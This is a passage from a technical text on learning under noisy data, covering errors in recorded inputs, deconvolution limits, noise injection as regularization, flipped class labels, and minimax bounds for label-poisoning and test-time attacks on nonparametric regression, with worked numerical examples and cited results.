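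Ma and colleagues describe a case in which language models seem to adapt to the difficulty of a task. Two examples were enough for the models to map a subfield to its field. They typically needed more for a rule that multiplies the position of a word's first letter in the alphabet by the word's number of letters and adds 1, so that "Cat" becomes 10. All the examples were correct, so this does not show how many wrong ones a language model can tolerate.

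## Noise that averaging does not remove

The learning guarantees so far assume that the label errors at every recorded input average to zero. Averaging many labels, whether in cells, by least squares or with attention weights, then recovers $f$. If the recorded inputs contain errors, or if the label errors are biased in one direction, the average is wrong, and more data does not correct it.

### Errors in the recorded inputs

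Suppose an instrument records $Z=X+U$ instead of the true input $X$. The input noise $U$ is independent of $X$ and has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The label still depends on the true input, so $Y=f(X)+\xi$. Least squares over all functions returns the average label at each input, a well-known fact that Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derives for networks. The network sees only $Z$, so with unlimited data it approaches

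$$\bar f(z)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z=z].$$

This is the average of $f$ over the true inputs that could have produced the recorded input $z$, so it is a blurred version of $f$.

The blur is easy to calculate on a circle of length 1, where the inputs 0.95 and 0.05 are 0.1 apart, as on a clock. Let the true inputs be evenly spread and the input noise Gaussian. Then $\bar f(z)$ is the average of $f(z-U)$, and a wave with $k$ periods keeps its shape but loses height:

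$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(2\pi k(z-U))\big]=e^{-2\pi^2k^2\sigma_x^2}\,\sin(2\pi kz).$$

With $\sigma_x=0.1$, $\sin(2\pi x)$ shrinks to 82% of its amplitude and $\sin(6\pi x)$ to 17%. The uniform errors are therefore 0.18 and 0.83, and neither more samples nor a larger network reduces them. White's consistency theorem still applies, but with $\bar f$ as the target.

Testing on held-out data does not reveal the bias if the test inputs contain the same noise. For $\sin(6\pi x)$ with exact labels, the blurred function $\bar f$ has a mean-square error of 0.49 on noisy inputs, compared with 0.50 for a network that always outputs 0 and 0.83 for the true function $f$. For predictions from equally noisy inputs, $\bar f$ is therefore a better choice than $f$. The bias matters to someone who wants to know $f$ itself, or who later applies the network to inputs from a better instrument.

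Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, demonstrated the effect with trained networks. The target was $y=2x$, with 1,000 true inputs spread evenly over $[-5,5]$ and Gaussian noise added to them. Ting compared a straight-line fit with a ReLU network that had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and measured the slope of the predictions against the true values. Without bias the slope would be 1. For linear regression, theory gives

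$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ is the standard deviation of the true inputs. The network followed the same curve, with slopes of about 0.9 when the input noise was a third of $\sigma_{\text{range}}$, 0.5 when it was equal and 0.1 when it was about three times as large. Weight decay of any strength left the slope unchanged.

Although the slopes match, the best flexible fit is not a flatter line, because its shrinkage comes from the ends of the range. When the noise is a third of $\sigma_{\text{range}}$, errors on either side of a record near 0 cancel, so the average label there is correct. But a record of 5 can only come from a true input of 5 or less, so the average label there is about 8.5 instead of 10. Such networks therefore underestimate extreme values in particular.

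The formula gives a 1% bias when the noise is a tenth of $\sigma_{\text{range}}$, a ratio common in astronomy. Ting's earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), found a bias of about 1% even for high-resolution stellar spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100.

### Undoing the blur

If the distribution of the input noise is known, dividing the estimated height of each blurred wave by $e^{-2\pi^2k^2\sigma_x^2}$ removes the bias but magnifies the random error in the estimate. With labels of order 1, that error is about $1/\sqrt N$ before the division. For $\sigma_x=0.1$ the consequences are as follows.

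| Periods $k$ | Share of height left | Division multiplies the error by | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 150 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 0.0072 | 140 | 1.9 million |
| 10 | $2.7\times10^{-9}$ | 370 million | $1.4\times10^{19}$ |

A million samples are therefore enough to recover waves of up to about six periods, and a million times more data raises this limit only to about eight. In general, the highest recoverable $k$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$. For a target of smoothness $s$, the waves beyond that limit contribute an error of about $k^{-s}$, so the total error falls like $(\ln N)^{-s/2}$. For a Lipschitz target, halving the error requires raising the number of samples to the fourth power, from a million to $10^{24}$.

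Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables*, proved that the best possible rate for any estimator, including a neural network of any size, depends on how quickly the factors fall as the frequency rises. For Gaussian noise, whose factors fall exponentially, the error shrinks only as a power of $1/\log N$. Nguyen and Pham Ngoc (2025), in *Adaptive estimation for nonparametric circular regression with errors in variables*, obtain a logarithmic rate when both the inputs and the outputs are angles. Their method sets the highest frequency to estimate using only the noise and $N$, so the smoothness of the target does not have to be known.

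The shape of the noise distribution matters more than its standard deviation. Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak, has the factor $1/(1+2\pi^2k^2\sigma_x^2)$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by this factor at ten periods multiplies the error by 21, compared with 370 million for Gaussian noise. The mean-square error at a point then falls like $N^{-2/7}$ for $s=1$, so halving the RMS error takes 128 times as many samples, compared with 8 times as many when the inputs are exact.

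All of this requires knowing the noise distribution. Otherwise the average labels do not determine $f$, even with unlimited data. In the example, they are the same for $\sin(2\pi x)$ with input noise of 0.1 as for $0.82\sin(2\pi x)$ with exact inputs. Measuring the same input twice helps estimate $\sigma_x$, because the difference between the two records has variance $2\sigma_x^2$. Sometimes the instrument's error is already known, as *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) points out for some medical devices.

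Ting's remedy for networks, LatentNN, treats every true input as another unknown. Training adjusts the weights of the network $g$ together with an estimate $\tilde X_i$ of each true input, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\frac{(Z_i-\tilde X_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{(Y_i-g(\tilde X_i))^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

For a straight line, this is a classical method called Deming regression. It reduced the bias in Ting's tests on one input, on several correlated inputs and on stellar spectra. It works best when the input errors are less than about half the range of the data, and it requires both noise levels to be known.

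For flexible networks, this sum alone does not determine $f$. A network that oscillates rapidly between the smallest and largest labels takes every label's value very close to every recorded input, so small shifts of the $\tilde X_i$ can make the whole sum almost zero, whatever $f$ is. The 1989 theorem guarantees that such networks exist, so the method needs something else, such as the architecture or a penalty on the weights, to keep $g$ simple. The method's success on simple targets doesn't conflict with Fan and Truong's bound, which concerns the hardest targets in a class.

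### Noise added on purpose

People sometimes add noise to exact inputs during training, shifting each input by a new random amount every time the network sees it and keeping its label the same. This also blurs the target function, but here they choose the size of the noise.

If training adds Gaussian shifts of standard deviation $h$ to the inputs and the network is unrestricted, the best fit to $N$ samples at a point $x$ is the average of the labels seen there. Sample $i$ appears near $x$ with frequency proportional to $e^{-|x-X_i|^2/(2h^2)}$, so this average is the Nadaraya-Watson estimate with bandwidth $h$. In the five-sample example from the discussion of prompts, a network trained this way with $h=0.25$ would predict 0.58 at $x=0.5$. The added noise keeps the network from fitting each label separately. The resulting bias disappears if $h$ shrinks slowly as the data grow, but measurement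 error does not shrink with more data.

Bishop showed that, for small $h$ and large data sets, the added noise acts approximately as a penalty on steepness. In place of noise, training can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]+h^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla g(X)|^2\big],$$

where $\nabla g$ is the list of slopes of $g$ in each input direction. To derive this, Bishop expands $g(x+u)$ for a small shift $u$, averages over the shifts, and drops a term with second derivatives because it nearly vanishes at the minimum.

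On the circle, the penalty smooths the function as the noise does, but twice as strongly. With $h=0.01$, the noise shrinks $\sin(2\pi x)$ by 0.2% and the penalty shrinks it by 0.4%. The dropped term is tiny at the minimum, but it changes where the minimum lies. Replacing $h^2$ with $h^2/2$ makes the penalty match the effect of the noise for small $h$.

### Flipped class labels

With yes-or-no labels, the best decision is "yes" wherever the probability $f(x)$ exceeds one half. Suppose that noise turns a "yes" into a "no" with probability $a$ and a "no" into a "yes" with probability $b$. The recorded labels are then "yes" with probability

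$$\tilde f(x)=b+(1-a-b)\,f(x),$$

and this is what a network learns from unlimited data.

Symmetric flips with $a=b<\tfrac12$ keep the decision boundary, since $\tilde f$ is above one half exactly where $f$ is. At a flip rate of 30%, an input that is positive with probability 0.6 is labeled positive with probability 0.54. The best decision is the same, but being equally sure of it takes about six times as many labels. The probabilities are also biased, since an input that is certainly positive is labeled positive with probability 0.7. Parity is an extreme case in which symmetric flips leave the best decision unchanged but can make it computationally hard to find.

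One-sided errors move the decision boundary. If 30% of the positives are relabelled negative, as when a screening test misses cases, then $a=0.3$ and $b=0$. The input whose true probability of being positive is 0.6 is now labelled positive with probability 0.42, so the decision reverses. The same happens wherever $f$ lies between 0.5 and 0.71.

If the flip rates are known, this bias is much easier to undo than input noise. Solving for $f$ gives $(\tilde f-b)/(1-a-b)$, which here multiplies any random error by only 1.4. Equivalently, one can leave the network unchanged and lower the threshold for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.35. If the rates are unknown, the recorded labels alone do not determine the right threshold.

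Some loss functions tolerate symmetric flips. With the absolute error, the losses for the labels "yes" and "no" add up to 1 for any output between 0 and 1. A symmetric flip rate of $a$ therefore only multiplies the average loss by $1-2a$ and adds a constant, so the best fit stays the same. These losses do not help with one-sided flips. For example, at the input that shows 0.42, the absolute error favours the answer "no".

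Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels*, give error bounds for ReLU networks trained on noisy class labels, including samples that depend on one another. For independent samples, ignoring constants and the dependence on depth, the bound has the form

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt N}+B^{-s/(d+1)},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights. The estimation term is on the left and the approximation term on the right. With the best $B$, the bound falls like $N^{-s/(2(s+d+1))}$. For ten inputs, $s=1$ and a million samples this is 0.56, too large to be useful. If the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, the 2 replaces $d$ and the value is 0.18.

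The bound is the same whether the labels are clean or noisy, but for a network trained on noisy labels, it covers only the excess error on fresh noisy labels, not the error on the true ones. A network that outputs 0.42 in the example above predicts the relabelled data as well as possible, so it satisfies a guarantee of this kind and still makes the wrong decision. Like most of the least-squares theory, the theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit.

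### A few altered labels in one place

An adversary who can alter a small share of the labels increases the uniform error most by concentrating the changes around one point. Suppose that $f(x)=\tfrac12$ for every $x$ in $[0,1]$, so that every label is a coin flip. The adversary changes some "no" labels to "yes" near a chosen point, so that the probability of a "yes" is 0.6 at that point and falls linearly to 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 on either side. This alters a tenth of the labels at the peak but only 1% of the labels over the whole interval, which is the area of the triangle between the raised probability and 0.5.

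The altered data now look exactly like unaltered data from a target with that bump, which has Lipschitz constant 1. No method can tell the two targets apart, so every method has a uniform error of at least 0.05 on one of them, however many samples there are. If the adversary spread the same changes evenly over the interval, the average label would move by only 0.01.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, proved the general version. If an adversary alters $q$ of $N$ labels, the uniform error for Lipschitz targets is at least of order

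$$\Big(\frac qN\Big)^{1/(d+1)}+N^{-1/(d+2)} .$$

The exponent follows from the same picture. A bump of height $a$ is about $a$ wide, so it covers a share $a^d$ of the samples. The noise hides part of the change, so the adversary has to alter only a fraction of order $a$ of the labels there, or $a^{d+1}$ of the whole sample. With 1% of the labels altered and constants ignored, the error $a$ is 0.1 for one input, 0.2 for two and 0.7 for ten. With one input and a million samples, about 100 altered labels cause as much error as ordinary noise. The RMS error is smaller, about 0.03 for one input and 1% altered labels.

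Ordinary averaging does far worse than this bound if the labels can take any value. In the five-sample example, raising the middle label by 100 moves the Nadaraya-Watson estimate at that point by 40. An attention head that computes this average from a prompt has the same weakness.

Zhao and Wan replace the squared error in the average with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They also widen the window over which the estimator averages. With one input, 1% altered labels and a window that extends 0.1 to either side, altered labels make up at most 5% of a full window, and at most 10% of a window cut in half by the end of the interval. The method's uniform error matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, a wide window increases the mean-square error where no labels were altered. A final step fixes this by replacing the estimate with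 the nearest Lipschitz function, which corrects a corrupted region using the values around it.

Smoother targets allow only smaller bumps. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, studied one-input targets whose squared second derivative has a bounded average. They used the smoothing spline, a least-squares fit with a penalty on curvature, and assumed that altered labels stay within a fixed range. The spline's uniform error tends to zero whenever the share of altered labels does. If $q$ of the $N$ labels are altered and $q$ is larger than about $\sqrt N$, the error is at most of order $(q/N)^{3/5}$, which is about 0.06 when 1% of the labels are altered.

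Their lower bound is only of order $q/N$, because their adversary overwrites every label in a short interval. The coin-flip argument gives a stronger bound. A bump of width $w$ in this class can be about $w^{3/2}$ high, and hiding it takes a share of about $w^{5/2}$ of the labels, so an adversary who controls $q$ of the $N$ labels can hide a bump about $(q/N)^{3/5}$ high. The spline is therefore close to the best possible for the uniform error. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) derives bounds for much more general classes of targets, including when the label noise is only known to have finite variance, but assumes a known distribution of inputs.

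A constant share of corrupted data also limits much simpler models. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) reviews linear regression with Gaussian data, where an adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of a share $\epsilon$ of the samples. The best possible error contains a term of order $\sigma\epsilon$ that no amount of data removes, and the classical estimator that achieves this error is computationally intractable. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, the term is on the order of 0.01. A straight line cannot bend to fit corrupted samples in one region, so the adversary gains nothing by concentrating them there.

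One practical defence for networks is to change the training loss. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using $\beta$-divergences* (2026) uses a loss that gives less weight to samples far from the current fit. In its simulations, networks trained with the Huber loss, a comparison method, had test errors roughly three to six times as large at the highest contamination level as at the lowest, depending on the target. Such losses work against conspicuously wrong labels, but they don't help against the adversary in the coin-flip example, because an altered "yes" looks like any other "yes".

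An attacker may also leave the training data alone and shift the input when the network makes a prediction. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, proved that the best possible uniform error is then of the order of the sum of two terms, the usual rate without an attack and the largest change that such a shift can cause in the value of any function in the target class. A shift of up to 0.1 can change $\sin(2\pi x)$ by as much as 0.62. More training data reduces only the first term.
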